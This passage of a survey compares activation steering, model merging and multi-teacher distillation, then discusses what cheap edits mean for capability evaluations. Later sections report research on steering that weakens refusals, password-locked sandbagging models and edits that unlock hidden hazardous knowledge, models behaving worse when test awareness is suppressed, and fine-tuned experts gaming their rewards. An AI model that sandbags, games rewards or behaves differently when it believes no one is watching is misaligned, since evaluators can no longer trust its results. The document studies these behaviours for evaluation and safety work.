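The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both models tested, a Llama model with 7 billion weights and a Qwen model with 14 billion (rank correlation 0.77). Steering vectors mostly kept working when the researchers added instructions to the prompt, but less well on average. They carried over best between prompts that already produced similar behaviour. This is a drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

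Adding an averaged vector can have the opposite of the intended effect on some questions. Suppose the activation differences between the target answer and its opposite are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0) for three questions. Their average, (1, 0), points in roughly the right direction for the first two questions but in exactly the wrong direction for the third, so adding it is likely to make the third question's target answer less probable.

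Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this explanation on 36 of these behaviour datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals where the individual differences pointed in similar directions to their average.

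Steering was also more reliable where the two groups of activations were more clearly separated. Braun projected each activation onto the line between the average for the target answers and the average for the opposite answers, then computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups on that line, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. With bell-shaped distributions, only about 2% of each group then lies on the other group's side of the midpoint. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ falls to 1 and about 31% lie on the wrong side. Datasets with a high d′ were easier to steer, so a developer can compute this number as an early warning before testing the vector.

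Braun suggests that some behaviours are too complex for a single straight direction. In support, the thesis reports that other linear methods could separate the two groups of activations even where they overlapped along the steering direction. This evidence is weak because each method had only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. With fewer points than dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. A test on activations that the methods had not trained on would be more informative.

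Braun tried seven kinds of prompts for computing the vectors, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, but none solved the problem. Between 29% and 43% of samples still moved the wrong way. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, but their average effects were similar, and they tended to fail on the same datasets. They agreed much less on individual questions, so a question that one vector pushes the wrong way may respond properly to another.

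These measures identify behaviours that are hard to steer, but they have not yet been shown to identify the individual user questions on which steering will fail. A reversal means only that the target answer became less likely, which may not change the model's choice.

### Prompts and fine-tuning as alternatives

Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them with steering on two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each of four layers, the benchmark takes 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder directions.

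A judge model gives each reply separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c). Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a fluent reply about the bridge that ignores the user's question gets zero.

Prompting was best at making the model produce a chosen concept, followed by fine-tuning. Of the steering methods, only ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it, was competitive with them. Directions from sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference between average activations. That difference was also among the best methods for detecting a concept in a text, but it was worse than prompting at producing one.

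The best scores are still well below the maximum. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), prompts that another language model wrote for each concept scored 1.079 out of 2 on Gemma 2 9B. The prompts averaged 93 tokens, so they were more detailed than a typical one-line request.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) responded to AxBench with RePS, a different way to train the vectors. RePS uses two replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the reply with the concept more likely relative to the other when the vector is active, and gives that reply extra weight if the unsteered model assigns it a very low probability. When the vector's direction is removed from the activations, training favours the ordinary reply instead.

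On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, RePS outperformed steering methods trained with the usual objective and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. When used to suppress concepts, it also withstood adversarial prompts that got around written instructions. But RePS requires gradient descent and pairs of example replies, so it lacks some of the simplicity that makes computed vectors attractive.

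*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders. It reports that most of their directions either respond to a concept in the text the model reads or affect the text it writes, but not both. Keeping only directions with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled the AxBench score for Gemma 2 9B. Sparse autoencoders then beat the other activation methods at one layer and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at another.

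*Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It selects the best of 20 steering strengths for each direction, while its prompts have no setting to tune. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift adapter scored 0.867 on Gemma 2 2B, close to LoRA's 0.914. So the gaps between methods depend a good deal on how much effort goes into choosing and training each edit.

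*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench because its concepts are often very fine-grained and its instructions do not test particular concepts. Most of the benchmark's tasks also only require mentioning a topic, which is easy to request in words. AxBench's ranking of methods may not hold for reasoning, where a developer may not know what to ask for. The benchmark also compares the methods separately, whereas Panickssery and colleagues often got the largest effect by combining a vector with a prompt.

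### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering applies the idea of opposite examples to the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, uses it to control traits such as flattery. The researchers describe the procedure in a blog post, also called *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*:

1. Ask the model simple questions with a system prompt that requests the trait, and again with one that requests its opposite.
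2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get the steering direction.
4. Add a multiple of this direction to the model's weights to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

If τ₊ and τ₋ are the two copies' task vectors, the edited weights are

θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ₊ − τ₋)

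For example, suppose τ₊ is (0.4, 0.3, −0.2) and τ₋ is (−0.2, 0.3, 0). Then τ₊ − τ₋ is (0.6, 0, −0.2). Both copies raised the second weight by 0.3, perhaps because both learned to write in the style of the training answers. The subtraction cancels this change, whereas adding τ₊ alone would have kept it.

Weight steering often gave more control than activation steering over behaviour in unfamiliar situations before general abilities declined. On tests of flattery that differed from the training questions, activation steering was surprisingly weak and often changed only the tone of the answers, while weight steering did more to change their content. Weight steering may generalise further because a weight change, unlike a fixed steering vector, can have different effects on different inputs.

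The researchers also steered models towards "evil" behaviour and asked them to choose between ethical and unethical actions. Activation steering carried over less well to direct multiple-choice answers. When the models reasoned first, it also caused more mismatches between their reasoning and their final choice. These results depended heavily on the question format.

The comparison used only one kind of activation steering, based on average differences for each trait, and tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions. Raj's results show how much such tests can miss. In an informal replication, one reader found that weight steering beat a carefully written prompt but did worse than eight methods that edit activations. Weight steering also requires two fine-tuning runs for each trait.

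### Steering that weakens safeguards

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through safety training, and this ability can deteriorate like any other. Emergent misalignment is an effect in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow field, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated fields. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that steering vectors can have a similar effect.

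Six unedited open models with 4 to 32 billion weights gave coherent harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in two collections of harmful requests. Steering raised the rate to between 11% and 62%, higher in every case than for models fine-tuned on the insecure code. The steered models' harmful answers covered many subjects and contained less stray code than those from the fine-tuned models.

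The vectors came from models trained on harmful or careless examples, so they transferred the effects of that training to models that hadn't received it. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code caused no comparable increase. The result is therefore a reason to check where a vector comes from, but it does not show that every steering vector makes a model dangerous.

The tests also may not have measured broad misalignment. Both collections consist of harmful requests, so a high score may only mean that the model has stopped refusing. Earlier work on emergent misalignment distinguished a loss of refusals from a broader change in behavior, such as giving hostile answers to innocent questions. Two experiments with the same model, collection and nominal strength gave rates of 23% and 13%, so the exact numbers depend heavily on other settings.

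Very strong steering reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero, but only because almost all the output had become incoherent. In a safety test that counts only harmful answers, this could look like an improvement. Testers should report coherence alongside the rate of harmful answers and try several steering strengths.

An edit made for a harmless purpose can still make a model less safe. Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and others in which steering a model to refuse fewer innocent requests, or to follow a required output format, made it more vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. They also cite experiments by Korznikov and others in which even random vectors weakened refusals. A developer who adds a vector for an ordinary purpose therefore has to repeat the safety tests with the vector switched on.

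### Does merging preserve safety training?

The effect of these edits on safety depends partly on where the safety training is stored. If a developer averages four experts made from the same base model, and only one has learned to refuse harmful requests, the average keeps just a quarter of that expert's weight changes. Huang, Li and colleagues found a similar risk with chat vectors. In one experiment, halving the coefficient sharply increased unsafe replies to prompts involving insults.

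If all four experts instead come from a model that already has safety training, their average keeps that model's original weights in full. The risk is then that fine-tuning has weakened refusals in each expert. If these effects add up, averaging the experts gives roughly the mean of their losses. Adding all their weight changes to the original model with a coefficient of 1 gives roughly the total, which could be much larger than the loss in any single expert.

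Zhu, Li and Cai measured a relatively strong interaction between code and safety vectors. This is another reason for caution, although the interaction could make a merged model refuse either less or more often.

Weight arithmetic can also repair safeguards. The ICLR paper reports that weight steering partly reversed the flattery and the loss of refusals caused by fine-tuning, while preserving the gains on the task. In one test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics questions, then gave it harmful questions written in the same style. A weight direction computed from a narrow set of plainly harmful requests helped restore refusals, but activation steering from the same data did not. Including refusal examples in the original fine-tuning also generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who still controls the training may not need weight arithmetic.

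The same kind of direction may help detect damage before anyone sees a harmful answer. The researchers compared the weight changes from fine-tuning runs with an "evil" direction, and the cosine similarity mostly identified the runs trained on data known to cause emergent misalignment. They regard this evidence as preliminary. A developer can't learn what has gone wrong from a single similarity score, and the direction may miss kinds of misbehaviour absent from its training examples.

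## Do released models use merging and steering?

Several developers of open models describe merging in their technical reports. Some of them average checkpoints saved during one training run, and others merge experts. For several large models from 2026, developers combined the experts through further training instead. There is much less evidence of steering in products.

### Averaging checkpoints from one run

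According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta produced the final pretrained version of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, by averaging checkpoints from the end of pretraining. The checkpoints came from the last 40 million tokens, over which Meta lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to zero.

Averaging has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate. Suppose a model with weights θ goes through three updates, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the developer saves a checkpoint after each. The average of the three checkpoints is

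θ + u₁ + ⅔u₂ + ⅓u₃

The later updates count for less, as they would if the steps had become smaller. This reduces the random movement from training on small batches of text. The match isn't exact, because smaller steps would have led the model through different weights and so to different updates. According to *Trajectory Soup* (2026), ByteDance examined the link between averaging and a falling learning rate in several kinds of language model in its 2025 work on Pre-trained Model Averaging.

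NVIDIA merged checkpoints of a model with 550 billion weights. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and merging those from the latest 500 billion, with coefficients chosen to imitate a falling learning rate. At the end of pretraining, the team compared many merges, covering between 125 billion and a trillion tokens. It picked one with a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code, then trained it further to produce the released model.

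Other developers average over much shorter periods. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model made by averaging the last six checkpoints, which span about 8 billion tokens, and says the average is consistently stronger than any one of them. *Puro-2B* (2026), which reports training a small model on consumer graphics cards for under $5,090, also averages six late checkpoints.

The measured gains can be tiny. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared checkpoint averages with the final checkpoint over five repeated training runs. An average of 16 checkpoints, weighted toward recent ones, needed 0.0011 fewer bits per byte to encode text than the final checkpoint, or about one bit per thousand bytes. A plain average of 32 checkpoints, covering a longer period, needed 0.0008 more bits per byte than the final checkpoint.

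Some developers try averaging and decide against it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 merges and kept an unmerged checkpoint as its main base model. Because all the checkpoints come from the same training run, averaging them can make the model slightly better at predicting text but can't combine two different sets of skills.

### Merging models with different training

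Meta also averaged models at each stage of post-training, using models from experiments with different data or settings, much like the model soups that Wortsman and colleagues made from image models.

Merging can also restore an ability that later training has damaged. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes training a small model on an extra 100 billion tokens to handle longer texts. According to Weights & Biases' *HuggingFace's new LLM SmolLM3*, the developers later trained the model on preferences between answers, then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint to keep it working well on long texts. Cohere found the same method useful for expert models that had trained on short texts, and says it can recover a significant proportion of the original ability.

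Cohere's *Command A* (2025) gives a detailed account of merging domain experts in a commercial model. The process has four stages:

1. Start every expert from the same instruction-following model, and let separate teams fine-tune them for domains such as code, safety and tool use.
2. Average the experts' weights to make one model.
3. Train a new set of experts from that model, using pairs of better and worse answers, and average them too.
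4. Train the merged model further to correct faults left by merging and to match human preferences.

The developers chose each expert's share of the average by hand, guided by tests of small variations. Raising an expert's share usually improved the merged model in that expert's domain, but the shares add up to 1, so the other experts' shares had to shrink, and the resulting drops in performance were hard to predict. More complex methods, including task vectors, did not improve results significantly. The team tracked 500 metrics, and testing each candidate model took far more time and compute than making it.

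Some experts damaged others when merged. To find them, the developers left out one expert at a time and checked whether the rest improved. Even small differences in how the experts formatted their answers could cause trouble, so each expert also trained on a little data from the other domains. *Command A* concludes that consistency between experts matters more than how good each one is alone. The finished model's benchmark scores also reflect the final stage of training, so they don't show how much merging contributed.

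### A merged model in daily use

The Russian company T-Tech runs a merged model for more than 200 internal applications. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues made it from Qwen3-32B, as they describe in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on all their data, then used reinforcement learning to train three experts from the result: one for general requests, one for following instructions and one for function calling (writing correct requests to software tools).

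They merged the experts with SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71 on the straight line and 1 on the arc. The two midpoints are almost identical when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, as the full weights of two fine-tuned copies usually do.

The table compares the merge with the experts and with joint reinforcement learning on all three goals. A judge model scores answers to the company's own requests, and the last two columns show results on a public function-calling test and its Russian version.

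| Model | Company requests | Instructions (Russian) | Functions (English) | Functions (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 66.0 | 78.7 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| General expert | 70.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 55.6 |
| Instruction expert | 64.3 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 59.8 |
| Function-calling expert | 62.7 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 66.7 |
| Merged model | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
| Joint training | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
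| Joint training, 1.7 times the budget | 70.5 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

The merge kept all of the function-calling expert's gain in English and about nine tenths of it in Russian. It kept three quarters of the general expert's gain, but only about 30% of the instruction expert's. No score is clearly above that of the relevant expert, so the merge combined the experts' skills with some losses. The order of merging also mattered, since merging the instruction and function-calling experts first gave an average of 69.0 on company requests, while the other two orders gave 65.1 and 66.0.

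Joint training with the larger budget did about as well, but it started from the general expert. Tsymboi and colleagues preferred separate experts because each one learned a different way to exploit its reward, and these problems were easier to correct one at a time. The instruction expert began writing nearly empty answers that satisfied the formal rules, and the function-calling expert called tools when it should not have.

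The merged model handles 116 million requests a month, half of the platform's traffic. The company also released a version trained without internal data, which scores about the same except on the company's own requests. This is good evidence that a merged model can work in production, though it comes from one organisation and one family of models.

### Distilling several teachers into one student

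The main alternative to merging experts is multi-teacher distillation, in which each expert scores a single student model's answers in its own subject. NVIDIA used it to combine more than ten experts in Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using it with seven experts, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) with twelve. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also used it.

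Fine-tuning the student on answers the experts have already written would be simpler, but those answers don't show the student how to continue after its own mistakes. *Open-MOPD* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* both give this as the reason for having the student write its own answers during training.

Distillation needs a lot of hardware. Twelve teachers of 250 billion weights each would not fit in GPU memory together, so the Solar team kept one there at a time and swapped in the others from ordinary memory. Each answer needs only one teacher, so the computation does not grow with the number of teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports using 128 GB200 nodes for a newer NVIDIA model. The Lightning model was trained without this stage.

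In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the experts' improvement each approach preserves. They trained six experts from a model with 35 billion weights, first with extensive supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the average score over the six subjects and the share of the experts' average gain that each combined model recovered.

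| Model | Average score | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Student before combination | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on experts' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain average of weights | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
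| Six separate experts | 73.67 | 100% |

Basic distillation did worse than TIES, despite the extra training. The full recipe did much better. It first merges the student with all six experts by averaging their weights, then starts distillation from the merged model. For each expert, it selects questions that the expert answers better than the original student, and it gives the experts equal influence even if some write much longer answers. A frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher to stop the student from drifting too far. Finally, the recipe can average lagging experts into the student again and run a short second round of distillation.

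Starting from the average helps because the student and its teachers then agree more about which tokens could come next. A teacher's feedback is harder to use if it favours tokens that the student would hardly consider. Liang and colleagues compared the 32 most likely next tokens from each model and measured how many they shared. For general reasoning, averaging raised the overlap from 68.8% to 75.3%.

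The differences look large as percentages because the whole gap between the student and the experts is only 3.6 points. Four of the six subjects also use private benchmarks that outsiders can't check. Wu and colleagues also found merging and distillation about equal, but their experts were trained only with reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues argue that such experts stay closer to the starting model, which makes them easier to combine by any method.

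Merging can only increase one expert's influence by reducing another's, while distillation can keep training the student on the questions it still gets wrong. A developer that has already paid to train a dozen large experts may therefore consider distillation worth its extra cost. For a smaller company, or one that has to rebalance its model often, merging may be the better choice because the average takes only minutes to compute.

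### Steering outside research

In May 2024, Anthropic publicly demonstrated steering with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had strengthened a sparse autoencoder direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. People could talk to it for about a day. The steering made the model bring up the bridge in all sorts of conversations but gave it no new capabilities.

Most other uses of steering are experiments. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should become a standard way to adapt language models, and review its use for style, truthfulness, refusals and switching between languages. The applications they describe are research studies, and none is a documented product that uses steering to widen a model's abilities. But a company could steer a model it hosts without telling users, so published work can't show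 how common the practice is.

Software is one obstacle to using steering. Ostermann and colleagues say that steering still depends on custom code and manual tuning, and they call for libraries of ready-made vectors and tested advice on choosing layers. LoRA fine-tuning already has widely used tools of this kind.

### Running an edited model

A merged model has the same shape as its sources, so ordinary software can run it. T-Tech serves its model with vLLM, a common program for running language models. Steering needs a program that can edit activations, and a service that processes several users' requests together has to apply each steering vector only to the right user's text.

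Steering adds little computation. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for each token. Adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers takes about 131,000 more additions, an increase of less than 0.001%. Methods that use a second model at every token, such as the hybrid by Venhoff and colleagues, require far more computation.

An operator can also keep several LoRA adapters beside one base model and load the right one for each request. If each adapter is 0.4% of the size of a 16-gigabyte model, ten adapters take up 640 megabytes, while ten complete fine-tuned models take up 160 gigabytes. Adapters used separately don't interfere with one another, but the operator needs a way to choose between them, and a request that needs two skills gets an adapter trained for only one. A merged model avoids that choice but may lose some of each specialist's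 skill, as T-Tech's did.

Mixture-of-experts models further complicate merging and steering. Here "experts" are sub-networks within one model, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 512 in each such layer and uses 22 at a time. If two fine-tuned copies route the same token differently, their average may send it to sub-networks that neither copy would have used. The A.X K2 team found it better to average the routers than to leave them out, but its checkpoints were very close together. Liang and colleagues also used a mixture-of-experts model, but their fine-tuned copies had drifted so far that the poor results of merging may have had nothing to do with routing. Steering can also affect routing, because the router's choice depends on the activations that the steering vector changes.

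The table compares the main ways of changing a model.

| Method | Data | Computing work | Access | Undoing it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction or a few examples | No training, but more tokens to read in each request | Text input | Change the prompt | How the model uses its abilities, and what information it has |
| Steering with a computed vector | From one pair of prompts to thousands of examples | A run on each example, plus tuning | Activations | Stop adding the vector | Mostly tendencies, style and the use of existing abilities |
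| Steering with a trained vector | Usually hundreds or thousands of examples | Gradient descent on the vector | Activations and gradients | Stop adding the vector | The same, plus a little new information |
| LoRA | Usually hundreds of examples or more | Training small matrices | Weights and gradients | Remove the adapter, if kept separate | Behaviour, knowledge and skills |
| Merging | None for the arithmetic, but test questions for tuning | A few operations per weight, plus evaluation | Weights of related models | Return to the saved originals | The mix of abilities that the sources learned |
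| Full fine-tuning | Often thousands of examples or more | Training every weight | Weights and gradients | Return to a saved copy | The widest range, including new skills |

Users of a closed model through its maker's service can usually only write prompts, unless the maker offers fine-tuning. The maker can use the other methods, as can anyone with a downloadable model.

### Is steering a form of adaptation?

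Ostermann and colleagues define adaptation as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements". This definition covers changes to the weights, the prompt or the activations. They recommend weight changes for broad, lasting effects, prompts for quick trials, and steering for changes that should be temporary or apply only in some situations.

The comparison of methods uses eight criteria, including reliability, data needs and how easily changes combine. Steering does best on reversibility, efficiency and specificity, which means changing the intended behaviour without disturbing others. The case that steering is reversible is strong, but its efficiency depends on the method, since trained vectors and sparse autoencoders must themselves be trained.

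The ratings for reliability and specificity are harder to accept. Ostermann and colleagues rate both computed and trained vectors as reliable, but steering often had the opposite of the intended effect in Braun's tests, and in Raj's it lowered mathematics performance despite a limit on losses in other tests. They based their ratings on a selection of published results, not new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive".

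They also cite the task vectors of Ilharco and colleagues to show that steering effects can be combined, but those are changes to weights, not activations. They rate combining steering vectors as only "mixed", which fits the direct evidence better.

This definition of adaptation is reasonable, but it is based only on behaviour. A prompt that makes a model answer in French meets it, even if the model learned French during pretraining. Steering can therefore count as adaptation if it works reliably enough, even when it gives the model no new ability.

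## What do cheap edits mean for judging what a model can do?

Before releasing a model, developers often test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Anyone who has the weights can edit the model afterwards. Merging takes a few operations per weight, and a steering vector may need only a handful of runs of the model. The original test may therefore understate what the edited model can do.

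### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for techniques that improve a model after its initial training. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the technique, and an ordinary model would need compute C′ to reach it, then

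compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

One example is Toolformer, a model with fewer than 7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and training Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain on those tests was at least 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used in the model's original training. Toolformer did no better on translation than before fine-tuning, so the gain there was 1.

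Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The survey covered tools, prompting, programs that organise a model's work, ways to choose among several answers, and better fine-tuning data, but not merging or steering.

Calculating a gain for steering can give a misleading result. With one trained vector per layer, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K, while a separate study measured the unedited 32-billion-weight version at 69.5%. If both versions were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 20 times the compute, so the vectors would have a gain of more than 20. But the larger model's score was probably low partly because of how it presented its answers.

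Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may only mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. The measure also fails when no unaided model can do the task, as could be true of a new skill, because then no value of C′ is large enough.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extends the measure to account for scale. If a new training method with compute C/f(C) matches an old one with compute C, the gain is f(C), which can change as C grows. If f is 2 for a small model and 10 for a large one, someone who applied the small model's gain to the large one would underestimate it fivefold. Nearly all the evidence on merging and steering comes from fairly small models, so the same problem would affect any estimate for the largest ones.

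Newer reports of improvement after pretraining do not always use this unit. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that a second version of the open model OLMoE Instruct raised its average score from 35 to 48 with most of the pretraining unchanged. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to project compute-equivalent gains for use in risk assessment, but acknowledges that the projection involves a lot of guesswork.

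### Unlocking an ability that a model hides

A model may also score poorly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, they build password-locked models, which are fine-tuned to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. Testers who don't have the password then try to recover the hidden ability.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and others, found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but that adding steering vectors failed, according to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Le and colleagues tried a different kind of activation edit. They recorded activations with and without the password, subtracted the averages, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction v. They then replaced each activation h with

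h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

The first two terms remove the activation's component along v, as in directional ablation. The last term replaces it with t, its average value when the model answers honestly. A search picks a few layers to edit, each time adding the layer that brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones.

In the locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value along v was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy changed little as the value was raised from −28, then jumped at roughly 31, about 61% of the way to 68. Ablation sets the value to 0, which is below that threshold, and it recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy. Moving a typical activation from −28 to 68 would take a vector of length 96 along v, so earlier steering attempts may have failed partly because the added vector was too short.

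On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. Random directions recovered none of it. On locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, the edit recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B.

These were multiple-choice tests. On programming tasks, the edit worked with three models specialised in code, but it was fragile on a general model and made that model's text less fluent. Circuit-breaking trains a model to disrupt its own activations on every run. The edit failed on models trained this way because later layers disrupted the edited activations again.

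The direction depends much more on how researchers taught the model to hide its ability than on the subject. A direction computed from school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. But a direction from a model prompted to underperform did not work on a password-locked model.

The main limitation is that the tester needs activations from honest answers. Someone who suspects a model of sandbagging has no password. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, replace the honest activations with artificial ones made from a few questions whose answers are known:

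1. Run the locked model on k multiple-choice questions and record its activations at one layer.
2. Set a target for each question in which the raw score of the correct answer is 5 points above that of the best wrong one.
3. Calculate how small changes in the activations would change the scores, and find a single vector that moves all k questions towards their targets. Use only the five directions with the strongest effect, since weaker ones may fit peculiarities of these questions.
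4. Use the shifted activations in place of honest ones to edit the model on new questions.

The researchers locked three models with 7 or 8 billion weights in two ways each, by prompt and by password. An edit made using 40 known answers raised average accuracy on new science questions from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning with LoRA on labelled answers reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit used 3,584 numbers, compared with about 10 million for LoRA.

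Forty answers to four-choice questions contain at most 80 bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model science. The recovered accuracy must therefore come from eliciting knowledge the model already had. The starting score of 5% is also evidence of this. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model is recognising the right answers and avoiding them. A real sandbagging model might be harder to detect because it could score the same as a weaker but honest model.

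Le and colleagues cite an argument by Che and others that editing a model's weights or activations gives an upper bound on its abilities, while prompting gives a lower bound. A successful edit certainly raises the lower bound, but an edit can fail because the tester used the wrong vector, layer or coefficient, so failure does not establish an upper bound. For now, testers should try prompts, fine-tuning and activation edits, and judge the model by the best result.

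### Steering a model that suspects a test

A model may also behave better during a test because it recognises the test. Developers have used steering to find out how much this affects their results.

Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the company found that the model became more aware of tests during post-training, and that sparse autoencoder directions related to evaluation became more active. Researchers steered the model with some of these directions, and with vectors computed from pairs of prompts that called a scenario real or fictional. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. A later blog post, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, gives a second-hand figure of 0% to 8% for the increase in misaligned responses.

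Steering can weaken safeguards even with random vectors, so some of the increase could come from the disturbance itself, and 8% should not be read as the model's true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. A control with random vectors of the same length would help to separate this effect from the effect of making the model seem less aware of being tested. Worse behaviour when the model seems less aware is still a useful warning.

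Anthropic continued this work with Claude Mythos. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for signs of test awareness in the model's activations, even when its text did not mention a test, and then studied the effect of suppressing them. *Section 4b*, another set of notes on the Mythos tests, describes steering with emotion vectors to investigate the cause of reckless actions rather than to add an ability. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration or caution had the opposite effect.

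Results from open models suggest caution about what such vectors represent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b with directions for flattery and for scheming raised its test awareness by similar amounts. A change in test awareness after steering therefore does not show that the model was scheming.

Prompts can also work better than steering vectors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that writes a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like a test. Adding a sentence to the system prompt denying that this was a test cut the marker's frequency almost to zero on every dataset, more than steering did. Telling the model it was in deployment had a much weaker effect than denying the test, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A tester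 can compare such prompts with steering, but a model might not believe a prompt, which is one reason to edit activations as well.

### Leaving a margin for later improvements

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test models with the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggest leaving a safety buffer by applying protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

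Anthropic's 2023 safety policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate has about a 90% chance of solving the task at least once in 22 attempts. The rule is a sensible precaution against edits that elicit an existing ability, because such an edit may only have to make an occasional success more frequent. It offers less protection against edits that transfer an ability or add a new skill, because the success rate before the edit could be zero.

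The size of the buffer should also depend on how well the original test brought out the model's abilities. Many of the largest gains from steering came from base models that failed to present their answers properly. If a tester has already corrected for this, used good prompts and allowed many attempts, there is less hidden ability for an edit to reveal.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

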